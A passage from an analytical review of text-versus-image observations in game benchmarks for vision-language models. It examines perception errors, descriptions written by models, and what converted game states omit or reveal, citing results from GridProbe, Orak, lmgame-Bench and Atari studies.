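| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 ± 1.4 | 21.0 ± 1.6 | −6.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 ± 1.2 | 25.8 ± 1.4 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 ± 1.4 | 15.4 ± 1.3 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 8.4 ± 1.3 | −8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 ± 1.4 | 14.9 ± 1.4 | +0.3 |

Scores for GPT-4o and the two Llama models fell by far more than their standard errors. Claude's gain is about as large as the uncertainty in the difference, so it may be due to chance.

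Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain probably has little to do with images. TextWorld has no pictures, so the image average seems to cover five games and the text average six. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero on TextWorld because Google's software flagged the prompts as unsafe. Without that zero, its text average rises from 21.0 to about 25.2, close to the 25.8 it got with images. Leaving out TextWorld may also shrink GPT-4o's loss, since GPT-4o was one of the two best models on that game.

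Paglieri and colleagues take the losses as a sign of severe problems with vision-based decision-making. But both conditions included the text, so BALROG's vision track doesn't test vision alone. A drop in score means that the image interfered with the model's use of the text. A steady score is even harder to interpret, because the model may have read the image well or ignored it. In Orak's Stardew Valley tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero from the image alone, yet it scored 53.6 from text and 49.8 from both, which could be mistaken for competent use of the screen.

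The same caution applies to BALROG scores for newer models. The research group Epoch AI republishes results from the benchmark's official leaderboard and describes the observations as text. Scores from text observations don't measure whether a model can read a screen.

Two 2026 papers tested the effect of adding an image to text and got different results. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of a set of grid puzzles from text, but only 2.8% when it also received the pictures that human participants had used. The paper reports that the model could not connect the two inputs well and had particular trouble indexing the grid. *StudentSim*, which trains models to imitate chess students, found almost no effect. A model that read the position as text scored 0.536, while a matching model that also received a picture of the board scored 0.537 and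 took about twice the resources to train. The picture added little because the text already specified the whole position. StudentSim also trained both models on its task, which may have taught the second one to ignore the redundant picture.

### Current models on Sokoban and mazes

The most careful replacement test of current models is GridProbe, introduced in *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It has 225 Sokoban levels and 225 mazes. Each board comes as a picture and as a character grid with the same information, and the prompts are identical except where they describe the input. In the interactive version, the model gives up to three moves at a time and then receives the updated board. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

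| Model | Sokoban, text | Sokoban, image | Maze, text | Maze, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.0 | 87.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 32.4 | 5.8 | 84.4 | 46.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.3 | 0.4 | 65.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.2 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

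The two top-scoring proprietary models showed no detectable difference between text and images in Sokoban. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.1 runs from a 2.2-point advantage for images to a 10.2-point advantage for text, so images could still lower its score moderately. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher with images, but within the margin of error. When the team allowed five or seven moves per turn, the gap between text and images stayed within four points. Both models failed mostly because they planned badly. Of their 140 failed attempts across both inputs, 131 ended with a push that made the level unsolvable.

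The gap is still wide for some of the open models, which are smaller. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost 26.6 points in Sokoban and 37.7 in the mazes when images replaced text. InternVL3.5-8B lost 56.9 points in the mazes but only 4.9 in Sokoban, where it could hardly have lost more because it solved only 5.3% of the levels from text. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to give its whole Sokoban plan at once, it solved 8.9% of levels from text and 1.3% from images, so the gap shrank to 7.6 points. A small gap can therefore mean that a model reads the screen well or that it plays badly with either input. Orak's low 2048 scores are ambiguous in the same way.

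A model can also score higher from images than from text. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct solved 32.0% of the mazes from images and 14.2% from text. But with either input, it did little better than guessing when asked what a single move would do, so its higher image score doesn't mean it plays competently.

Another paired test shows that even a strong model can do much better with text than with pictures. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave models 100 mazes as pictures, then gave two Claude models the same mazes as text. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 from pictures and 90 from text. With a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 from pictures and 80 from text. The paper instead compares the 80 with the 6 that Sonnet solved from pictures with reasoning switched off. Models from other companies did much better with pictures. GPT-5.5 solved 96 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79. The paper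 did not test these two on text, but GPT-5.5 could have solved at most four more mazes.

The gap has narrowed, though unevenly. In lmgame-Bench, models from 2025 such as o4-mini got several times as many Sokoban boxes onto targets when they had a table, whereas GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash now solve over 80% of GridProbe's levels from pictures alone. This comparison is rough because the levels and harnesses differ. Claude still had a gap of 59 points in April 2026, though a newer version may have closed it. GridProbe and the maze benchmark also use small, tidy grids, and a model that reads a Sokoban board perfectly may still misread Stardew Valley's much busier screen.

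### How much of the gap is misreading?

Much of the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's text and picture scores came from miscounting rows and columns. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues asked it for the coordinates of a marked cell, it answered correctly 83.3% of the time from text and 23.3% from pictures. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the picture raised its accuracy from pictures to 75.4%. These labels also raised its picture score in interactive Sokoban from 5.8% to 18.7%, which closed about half of the gap with text. When it had to plan a whole maze at once, they raised its score from 13.8% to 38.7%, which closed 71% of the gap.

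Zhang, Tan and colleagues got stronger evidence by training only the parts of the model that process images, using 20,000 questions about what was where on a board. The model's interactive Sokoban score from pictures rose to 20.4%. The training included no mazes, yet the share of mazes it solved in one go from pictures rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, compared with 52.0% from text after training. Since the part of the model that reasons was unchanged, the improvement must have come from reading the images better.

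Evidence from chess supports the same conclusion. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* trained two models of similar size on the same million puzzles, one reading positions as text and the other as images. The models reached similar accuracy and failed in similar ways.

Image scores also depend on how the game draws its board. GPT-6.1 found 89.7% of marked cells on GridProbe's Sokoban boards, but only 43.3% on mazes drawn in flat colours without grid lines. Adding row and column numbers raised the maze score to 88.8%. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), three models averaged F1 scores of roughly 63 to 84 on grids marked with typed symbols, but only 29 to 39 on grids marked with filled squares. Claude and Gemini transcribed a sparse grid perfectly when each square had a 0 or 1 printed inside it. Different graphics could therefore raise or lower a game's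 image score without any change to the rules.

Misreading may not explain every drop in score, however. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested seven models on ordinary written questions, presented either as text or as pictures of the same text. The models gave much shorter answers to the pictures, without step-by-step working, and the paper identifies this, rather than failure to read the words, as the main cause of their lower scores. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, by contrast, seems to have misread its boards. In 78% of the cases where it wrongly predicted the result of a move from a picture, it also put the player in the wrong starting cell. Final scores alone can't distinguish misreading from shortened reasoning, which can also lower scores sharply. With its reasoning setting at "none", GPT-5.5 solved 15 of Rodríguez Salgado's 100 maze pictures, compared with 96 at "medium".

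## What happens to perception errors when a model writes the description?

When a VLM writes the description from a screenshot, perception errors still occur, but at an earlier step, and the model that chooses the action may accept them as facts. A table that code reads from the game engine removes these errors. Some models still play better when a prompt makes them list what is on the screen before they choose a move, but others can play worse. In the arcade game Space Invaders, adding a self-written list of objects to the screenshot raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 80 to 150 and lowered GPT-4o's from 130 to 65.

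### How a misreading becomes a fact

In the earlier Sokoban example, a VLM listed the target at (3,3) when it was at (1,3). The list still describes a possible board, so a model that receives only the list cannot spot the mistake. A model that also receives the screenshot can compare the two, but it has to notice the conflict and decide which to believe.

Suppose the description is right about an important fact with probability *q*, and the deciding model would read the same fact correctly from the screenshot with probability *r*. If the model always trusts the description, the description helps only when *q* is greater than *r*. If the model catches a share *d* of the description's errors and never rejects a correct statement, it is right with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*. With *q* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.85, the model must catch more than 40% of the errors for the description to help. With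 a table read from the game engine, *q* is close to 1, so there are almost no errors to catch.

Models sometimes follow text that conflicts with the picture. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had VLMs play 20 Atari games from screenshots, with short written notices when the score changed or the player lost a life. In one game, GPT-5.4 Mini took an old notice of a score gain as evidence that its upward shots were still hitting, and kept firing upwards whatever the current frame showed. A VLM judge attributed 22.4% of failures in two weaker model settings to this kind of reliance on old text, and 4.9% in two stronger ones. The notices were correct when the harness issued them, so the text was outdated rather than false, but a model would need to make the same check against the picture to catch a false description.

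Errors can also grow before the agent makes a decision. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, one layer of code extracts the game state and a second converts it into a form that a strategy can use. For the game Knife Hit, the first layer was 74% accurate and the second only 3%. For comparison, a step that needs 12 independent readings to be correct, each with a 74% chance, succeeds about 3% of the time. A misreading can also persist in an agent's stored state and affect later decisions, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where It Breaks*, a study of a Pac-Man agent.

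### Frames, true symbols and self-written symbols

Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, compared engine-read and model-written lists in the same games. They call the lists "symbols". Each list names the objects and gives their coordinates and sizes. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o played under four conditions:

- the frame (the screenshot) alone
- the frame plus true symbols from the game program
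- the frame plus symbols that the same model had just extracted from it
- true symbols alone

The games were Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders on the Atari, a VizDoom scenario in which the player stands still and shoots approaching enemies, and a kitchen in the household simulator AI2-THOR, where the player collects food and puts it on a counter. The true symbols for Atari came from lists that OCAtari reads from memory. The game paused at every frame while the model chose an action, and a run lasted 600 frames (300 in AI2-THOR). Each score is the average of two runs. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the VizDoom score is the number of kills.

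| Model and input | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | VizDoom | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, frame | −16.0 | 0.0 | 80 | 5 | −1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, frame + own symbols | −3.0 | 12.0 | 150 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, frame + true symbols | −1.0 | 12.0 | 175 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, true symbols alone | −14.0 | 0.0 | 90 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, frame | −7.0 | 7.0 | 95 | 11 | 5 |
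| Gemini 2.5 Pro, frame + own symbols | −3.0 | 10.0 | 80 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, frame + true symbols | −1.0 | 12.0 | 170 | 13 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, true symbols alone | −12.0 | 3.0 | 95 | 12 | −3 |
| GPT-4o, frame | −5.0 | 7.5 | 130 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, frame + own symbols | −6.5 | 8.0 | 65 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, frame + true symbols | −3.0 | 13.0 | 185 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, true symbols alone | −14.0 | 0.0 | 105 | 3 | −1 |

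Adding true symbols to the frame raised the score in all 15 model-game pairs. With only two runs per cell, no single difference is secure, but 15 out of 15 is unlikely to be luck. Self-written symbols raised nine scores and lowered six. Claude improved in all five games, while Gemini and GPT-4o each improved in two and got worse in three. (The paper counts GPT-4o's −6.5 in Pong as a modest gain, but it is lower than the −5.0 from the frame alone.)

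Claude's list of objects added no information about the current position beyond what was in the frame, so its gains must come from using the same picture better. According to Baghel and Chopra, Claude kept making the same wrong moves in Pong and Breakout when it had only the frame, because it misidentified the paddle and its position. Listing the objects first raised its Breakout score to the score it got with true symbols. Some of the improvement may come from calling the model twice per frame, since no condition gave it a second call without a list.

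The losses are more surprising because the prompt included advice to use the symbols when they were reliable and rely on the picture if they seemed incomplete. Gemini and GPT-4o still did worse in Space Invaders and VizDoom. They may have had trouble identifying doubtful entries. The extraction step asked for a confidence score for each object, but the printed example of the decision prompt gives only positions and sizes, so a guess looks the same as a clear sighting. The printed prompt for the true symbols, by contrast, labels them as ground truth. The two conditions therefore differ in more than accuracy, and a model may also have used the true list more because of that label.

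### How accurate were the lists?

Baghel and Chopra scored each model's lists on 100 frames per game with two measures. F1 combines the share of listed objects that are really there (precision, *P*) with the share of real objects that are on the list (recall, *R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a frame has 30 objects and a model lists 20, of which 10 are right, then *P* is 0.5, *R* is 0.33 and F1 is 0.4. The other measure, intersection over union (IoU), compares the box the model draws around an object with the true box. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. In the paper's printed example, the Breakout paddle is 128 pixels wide and 13 high. A box of the correct size but 32 pixels too far right has an IoU of 0.6. A box 13 pixels too low has an IoU of zero, even though it gives the exact horizontal position, which is what matters for catching the ball.

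| Model | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.715 | 0.533 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.189 | 0.202 |
| GPT-4o | 0.124 | 0.128 |

The only model with fairly accurate lists was also the only one that gained from them in every game. This fits the paper's conclusion that self-written symbols help only when they are accurate, but three models are too few to establish it. The test frames included deliberately hard cases, such as balls near corners, so lists made during ordinary play may have been more accurate.

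The paper attributes the losses in Space Invaders to the 20 to 50 objects on the screen overwhelming Gemini and GPT-4o, but this explanation has less support. The F1 scores it cites are averages across all three Atari games, and it gives no separate Space Invaders scores for these two models. Claude's scores show the opposite pattern, with a higher F1 in Space Invaders (0.75) than in Pong (0.58), which has only two to four objects.

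It is also odd that Gemini improved in Pong and Breakout with such poor lists. This may be because F1 gives every object equal weight, while play depends mostly on the ball and the paddle. The coordinate scale may also explain it, since the printed extraction prompt asks for the corners of each box but does not specify a scale. A model that answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of in pixels would get a very low F1, but its list would still put the ball on the correct side of the paddle. Gemini 2.5 Pro can see a good deal in an Atari frame. When Fu and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about still frames, such as whether the player was to the left or right of a target, it answered 93% correctly.

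Their test also covers newer models. It has 20 questions about still frames, 20 about motion across several frames, and 10 about the best next action. Each next-action question has a short and a long version. The models answered every question five times.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Still frames | Motion | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (default) | 93% | 54% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 100% | 69% | 82% |
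| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (low) | 61% | 65% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 65% | 72% | 67% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions would probably be reliable about where things are but much less reliable about where they are going. Claude Opus 4.6 came last on still frames, although an older Claude wrote by far the best lists for Baghel and Chopra, so a designer can't assume that one company's models will always describe screens best. Fu and colleagues describe a Breakout game in which the model got the direction of movement wrong. They found that such errors can carry over into the plan, and that further reasoning may not correct them.

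### The size of the picture

Enlarging the picture roughly doubled the accuracy of Claude's lists. An Atari frame is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and Baghel and Chopra stretched it to 1280 by 720 for their main tests. They also measured Claude's F1 at three other sizes. The averages below come from the three rows.

| F1 by frame size | 160 × 210 | 640 × 840 | 720 × 720 | 1280 × 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
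| Pong | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Breakout | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Space Invaders | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The paper gives the average for the 640 by 840 frames as 0.71, but that is the Space Invaders figure, and the correct average is 0.64. The error matters because 640 by 840 is the only enlargement that keeps the frame's proportions, and 0.71 would make it the best size when it actually scores slightly below the two distorted ones. In a smaller discrepancy, the paper reports Claude's overall F1 as 0.68 here but 0.715 in the comparison of models, at the same frame size.

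The enlargement fills in new pixels by blending neighbouring ones, so it adds no detail about the game. A harness can therefore make a description much better or worse just by changing the image size. The paper also says that lists made at the original size harm play, which may be true, but this test measured only the accuracy of the lists, not game scores.

### Adding errors on purpose

Baghel and Chopra tested how much accuracy matters by moving every object in the true symbols by a random amount, drawn separately for each object and frame. The noise level is the standard deviation of these shifts as a share of the frame's width or height. Claude and GPT-4o played ten runs of 300 frames at each noise level.

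| Noise level | Pong, Claude | Pong, GPT-4o | Breakout, Claude | Breakout, GPT-4o | Space Invaders, Claude | Space Invaders, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | −2.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 53 | 86 |
| 10% | −2.2 | −3.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 57 | 43 |
| 20% | −2.2 | −3.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 57 | 69 |
| 30% | −2.2 | −3.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 88 | 66 |
| 40% | −2.2 | −2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 52 | 62 |

Even the lowest noise level in this test, 10%, spoils most of the information needed to catch a ball. The paper calls this level low noise and describes it as "just 16–20 pixels of error", but those are pixels of the original frame, which is 160 wide. On the enlarged frame that the models saw, 10% is 128 pixels horizontally, the full width of the Breakout paddle. The listed distance between the ball and the paddle is even less reliable because each gets its own error. At the 10% level, the error in that distance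 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 paddle widths (√2 × 16 pixels, for a paddle 16 pixels wide on the original frame). The listed distance is correct to within half a paddle only about 28% of the time at the 10% level, and 7% at the 40% level.

The scores fall surprisingly little for errors this large. In Breakout, 10% noise lowered Claude's score by 14% and GPT-4o's by 20%. The paper reports a drop of 30–40% at this level, but that fits the 20% level better. Claude's scores also suggest that the symbols still helped at higher noise levels, although the paper concludes that from 20% on they have no clear advantage over the frame alone. With 40% noise, Claude scored 2.8 in 300 frames of Breakout, whereas from the frame alone it had scored nothing in 600. The noise changed the objects' positions but not their names, so the list still identified the player's paddle, which Claude had failed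 to do by itself. Part of a list's value may therefore come from its labels rather than its coordinates.

In Space Invaders, the noise had no consistent effect. Claude's best score came at the 30% level, while GPT-4o's score halved at 10% but partly recovered as the noise increased. Baghel and Chopra point out that the aliens are so densely packed that even random shots hit some of them. If Claude's rise from 53 to 88 is luck, then averages of ten runs can differ by 35 points by chance. Averages of two runs vary about 2.2 times as much, so the contrast between Claude's rise from 80 to 150 and GPT-4o's fall from 130 to 65 with their own symbols could be partly or wholly due to chance.

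A VLM may also miss an object, invent one or give it the wrong name, and the noise test includes none of these errors. The test treats position errors as independent, but *Seeing Without Understanding* found that neighbouring pieces on a misread board tend to shift together. If the ball and the paddle both shift ten pixels to the right, the model will still move the paddle the correct way. Independent errors make the test harsher than real misreading, while the missing error types make it gentler, so designers can't use it to work out what F1 a description needs to be useful.

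### Are true symbols enough without the picture?

Baghel and Chopra's scores are too mixed to support their general conclusion that even perfect symbols are insufficient without the frame. Models scored higher with true symbols alone than with the frame alone in five of the 15 model-game pairs, the same in two and lower in eight. GPT-4o scored lower with the symbols in every game, but Claude scored higher in four and the same in the fifth. In VizDoom, Claude and Gemini each got 12 kills with symbols alone, close to the 14 and 13 they got with symbols and frame together.

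Differences between the prompts also confound the comparison. The paper says that its prompts contain no strategy hints and differ only in whether they include the image or the symbols. But the printed symbols-only prompt for Breakout has its own strategy rules, coordinate scale and answer format. It also tells the model to use the ball's velocity and check whether the ball is falling, while the printed example gives only positions and sizes, with the ball at (53,147) and the paddle at (47,189). The model has no earlier frames from which to work out the direction. A single screenshot doesn't show the direction either, so the missing velocities can't explain the whole gap between true symbols with and without the frame. Still, only the symbols-only prompt bases its strategy on velocities that the model doesn't have.

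The two scores of exactly zero in Breakout could also come from a failure to serve the ball, since a model that never serves would score zero no matter how well it understood coordinates. The player has to press a button to serve, and Fu and colleagues warn that the game can stall if a model fails to do so. The frame-only prompt describes the fire button as often serving the ball, but the symbols-only prompt just lists the button.

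In puzzles where nothing changes between moves, models can do very well without a picture, as GPT-6.1 did on GridProbe's Sokoban levels. For moving games, a fair test would use the same prompt with and without the frame. The prompt would list each object's last few positions or its velocity, both of which the game program can supply.

### When one contestant describes the game for all

Baghel and Chopra had every model write its own symbols. *lmgame-Bench* reads its grid games from the engine, but for Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney it has o3 describe the visual elements for every model tested, including o3 itself. The Mario score is the distance travelled before Mario loses three lives, and the Ace Attorney score is the number of correct actions before five wrong ones. The Mario scores are averages of three runs, except for o1 and o3, which had one run each. The Ace Attorney scores all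 come from single runs.

| Model | Mario, no harness | Mario, harness | Ace Attorney, no harness | Ace Attorney, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,540 | 1,268 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,430 | 1,419 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,541 | 1,395 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,025 | 1,498 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 786 | 1,469 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,991 | 2,126 | 0 | 2 |
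| GPT-4o | 1,028 | 2,047 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 1,434 | 855 | 3 | 16 |
| o3 | 1,955 | 3,445 | 8 | 16 |
| o4-mini | 1,348 | 1,448 | 2 | 4 |
| Random play | 987 | | 0 | |

In Mario, six models got further with the harness and four did not get as far. The average gain of 289 is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and just over half of it comes from o3's single run. The ICLR version gives o3 a lower score with the harness, which would shrink its gain from 1,490 to 312 if its score without the harness stayed the same. In Ace Attorney, the average gain of 3.2 correct actions is significant (p = 0.043), but o1 and o3 account for 21 of the 32 extra actions.

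These scores don't show how much the descriptions contributed, because the harness also switches on memory and the team did not test the two modules separately in these games. A tested model may have gained from o3's description, from the record of its own moves or from the reflections that o3 apparently wrote. The team thinks that descriptions matter less here than tables do in the grid games, and that performance still depends mainly on each model's own vision.

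In Mario, there may have been few perception errors for a description to fix. The conference slides for *lmgame-Bench* report that models could describe the scene and plan to jump over a pipe, but misjudged how long to hold the jump. The models also saw only one image after each action, so when Mario was in mid-air, they couldn't tell how high he had already jumped.

Using one of the tested models, o3, to write the descriptions makes every other model's score depend partly on how accurately o3 reads the screen. If o3 overlooks a pit, all the models receive the same faulty description, and a model that reads the screen better than o3 gains only if it relies on its own reading over the text. A model that reads the screen poorly benefits from o3's more accurate reading. Both effects make the models look more alike in perception than they are. o3 is also the only model whose score does not depend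 on another model, and it may find its own wording easier to follow. It is unclear from the scores whether o3 has such an advantage, since it gained the most in Mario but gained less than o1 in Ace Attorney.

In Ace Attorney, o3's descriptions may also include plot details it has memorized, which could give hints to every model being tested. When the *lmgame-Bench* team asked 11 models to reproduce the game's script, those that matched it more closely tended to score higher in the game (r = 0.77), and o3 matched it most closely. The team then replaced names, paraphrased the text and told models to forget the game. The correlation fell to 0.62 and was no longer significant, but this second test had only six models, too few to show that memorization no longer affected scores.

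Using a describer that isn't a contestant would remove o3's special position, but the contestants would still share the describer's errors. To measure those errors, the team could have several models describe the game and let each contestant play from each description. If the ranking changed with the describer, the scores would partly reflect which model wrote the text. A simpler check is to compare the descriptions with the game's own data, as Baghel and Chopra did for Atari. In Super Mario Bros., the benchmark already tracks Mario's horizontal position to compute the score.

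## What does the conversion leave out, and what does it give away?

A table of the game state leaves out whatever its programmer did not copy, most often movement and appearance. It can also give a model facts that a player would have to look for, remember or work out. The text that Park and colleagues use for Street Fighter III does both within a few lines. It describes the distance between the fighters only as "very close", "close" or "far", which is less precise than what a player can see on the screen, but it gives each fighter's health as an exact number, such as 161, where the screen shows a bar.

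### Motion and timing

A table of positions contains no velocities unless someone adds them, and a single screenshot doesn't show them either. Suppose Mario is in mid-air, moving right at *u* pixels per frame with a vertical speed of *v*, and gravity changes that speed by *g* every frame. He will land 2*v*/*g* frames later and 2*uv*/*g* pixels further right if he is rising than if he is falling from the same point at the same speed. With *u* = 2, *v* = 3 and *g* = 0.5 (round numbers, not the game's own), the landing points are 24 pixels apart, or one and a half blocks. His coordinates are the same in both cases, so a model that receives only the current table can't tell whether he will clear a pit.

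Park and colleagues saw this kind of failure. Most of the models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, often misjudged the curve of Mario's jump while he was in mid-air, even though the text listed the objects' coordinates. A model could also make this mistake by getting the physics wrong, so the missing velocity may not be the whole explanation.

A single table of positions doesn't show speed, but a model can work it out by comparing two consecutive tables. Orak's reflection step gives the model the previous and current states and prompts it to analyse the last action. In one example, Mario and the bricks in front of him have the same coordinates in both states, and the model concludes that he is blocked and should jump higher. With reflection, the small model Llama 3.2 3B got 32.4% of the way to the flag on average over 20 runs, compared with 21.2% without it. GPT-4o went from 29.6% to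 32.3%, which is within the noise. The model also writes a critique in this step, so Llama's gain may not come entirely from the second table.

A longer history doesn't necessarily help. When Li and colleagues gave models up to 20,000 tokens of earlier states, actions and messages in their arcade-style games, reasoning errors compounded and performance did not improve significantly. Models can also do well without any history. Gemini 3 Flash and o3-mini each won 80% of their games of Aliens, a shooting game with moving targets, using only the current grid. All nine language models lost every game of Boulderdash, which has falling rocks and fast enemies, while the best search program won 56%. But Boulderdash also has large levels and a puzzle element, so those losses can't be attributed to missing information about motion.

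Harnesses often remove time pressure too, by pausing the game while the model thinks. Park and colleagues normally do this in three games, but they tested StarCraft II without the pauses. Against a hard computer opponent, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from winning every game to winning none. Against an easy one, only GPT-4o still won. GPT-4o took about 27 seconds per step and Gemini took 99, but GPT-4o mini lost even though it took only 20. Pausing also helps a model that plays from screenshots, so this effect comes from the harness's timing, not from the conversion to text.

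### Layout, appearance and unlisted clues

Coordinates preserve a layout, but the model has to reconstruct it. Orak's Mario text gives the top-left corner of each object, and another part of the prompt gives the sizes, so the model has to combine the two to work out whether Mario fits under a row of bricks. A list of solid objects has no entry for a pit, so the model has to infer one from a gap in the ground. In Stardew Valley, the model doesn't need the layout, because the harness has one action that waters every dry crop and another that tills a chosen number of tiles in a fixed order.

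Appearance and animation are harder to put in a list. The example prompt that Park and colleagues print for Street Fighter III has no entry for a fighter's pose or a fireball in flight. After a failed throw, the model's input showed only that the opponent's health had not changed and the distance had grown. The model inferred that the opponent had either evaded or countered the throw, while someone watching the fight would have seen which one happened.

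In Her Story, the player searches a database of filmed police interviews. The model receives a transcript of each clip it plays, without the interviewee's gestures and expressions. Park and colleagues point out that adding a screenshot doesn't restore them, because the screenshot shows the database's main page and not the video. The scores can't be used to tell how much this matters, because they measure the share of the game's 271 clips that the player has opened, whether or not the player understood them. GPT-5 opened 74.9%, and three human novices averaged 72.6%.

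Some visual details remain in the text because a programmer realised that they mattered. In Ace Attorney, testimony that the player can challenge appears in green, so Orak's text keeps the colour code and the prompt explains it. In Her Story, the text for each clip describes the interviewee's outfit. If the truth depended on a ring or a bruise that nobody had described, the model could not discover it.

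### Facts that are not on the screen

In six of Orak's games, the text includes information missing from the screenshot, such as inventories and details of characters or items outside the current view. Some of these additions save the player very little effort. For example, Slay the Spire's text includes the player's whole deck of cards, which a person can check by opening a menu.

Minecraft is a more serious case. Its environment provides no picture of what the character sees, so Park and colleagues left it out of their image tests. The model has a command that finds and mines a named type of block within a radius of 32 blocks. That radius covers about 137,000 blocks, of which a player sees only the exposed surfaces. Orak takes its commands from Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, object that Voyager's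 block search can find iron ore 20 blocks underground, where no player could see it. A player has to explore or dig to find that ore, so the text removes part of the game.

A table read from the game's memory doesn't have to reveal unseen places. In Pokémon Red, Orak's map shows unexplored squares as question marks and uncovers an area ten squares wide and nine high around the player, the area that fits on the Game Boy's screen. But the map reveals the size of the room in advance, and it keeps every square already uncovered, so the model doesn't have to keep track of them.

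### Work that the text has already done

In the five games that Orak also tests with images alone, a person could in principle write the text from the screenshot. The text therefore reveals no hidden information, but it may still include things the player would otherwise have to work out. In Baba Is You, three word tiles in a row, such as WALL IS STOP, make a rule. Scanning the board for the active rules is part of the puzzle, but Orak's text lists them for the model.

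Exact coordinates have a similar effect. A player judges by eye whether Mario is close enough to a pipe to jump, while a model given the text can subtract one coordinate from another. The text for Pokémon Red also labels one figure as the player's mother and a square that leads to another map as a "WarpPoint", so the model doesn't have to interpret the shapes. But a model can ignore such help. Park and colleagues report that o3-mini scored zero in this game partly because it kept walking down, apparently assuming that the exit was in that direction.

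Some conversions also give away which actions are legal. In Ace Attorney, the harness numbers the currently possible actions and the model answers with a number, so it doesn't have to discover what the game allows. In Darkest Dungeon, a game of turn-based fights, the text lists each hero's available skills and the positions each skill can target. Two small models still tried skills that the hero could not use from its position and attacked enemies out of reach.

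The least visible way the conversion helps the model is by selecting which information to include. Park and colleagues acknowledge that Orak's text hides information unnecessary to gameplay, which makes the environments easier for language models to reason about. They leave tests with the full state for future work, so Orak's scores don't show how much the filtering helps.

In Stardew Valley, the information in the prompt could help a lot. It includes a table of four crops with their costs, selling prices and growing times. A parsnip seed costs 20 gold and grows in four days into a parsnip worth 35, or 1.75 times the outlay. A cauliflower returns 2.19 times the outlay but takes 12 days. Three rounds of parsnips fit into the 13-day test and would multiply the money by about 5.4, if the character had enough energy to tend them all. A newcomer to the game would first have to gather these figures,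 and also realise that the villagers, the fishing and the mine don't matter for this score.

### When a description names the clue

In a detective game, a text description of a picture can give away part of the puzzle or leave out a clue needed to solve it. Suppose a witness claims to have found a body at one o'clock, and a photograph of the room shows a clock that stopped at three. A player has to notice the clock among everything else in the photograph. A description such as "a living room with a stopped clock showing 3:00" reduces the task to comparing two times in a text. If the description omits the clock and says only "a photograph of a living room", the contradiction is impossible to find.

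Any description of a photograph involves choosing which details to mention, and that choice changes how hard the puzzle is. If the photograph has 30 details that might matter and the clock is the right one, a player who picks at random has a 1 in 30 chance of finding it. A description that mentions only three details raises the chance to 1 in 3 if it includes the clock and lowers it to zero if it doesn't. A longer description gives away less, but the model has to read more irrelevant detail.

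*lmgame-Bench* states that its perception module for text-based games provides "critical visual cues". In Ace Attorney, o3 decides which cues are critical, and it may already know the plot. Clues written in the original game don't raise this problem. For example, Orak's Ace Attorney text includes a record of a power cut from noon to six, which a person playing the game also reads about.

### Did the models remember the trial?

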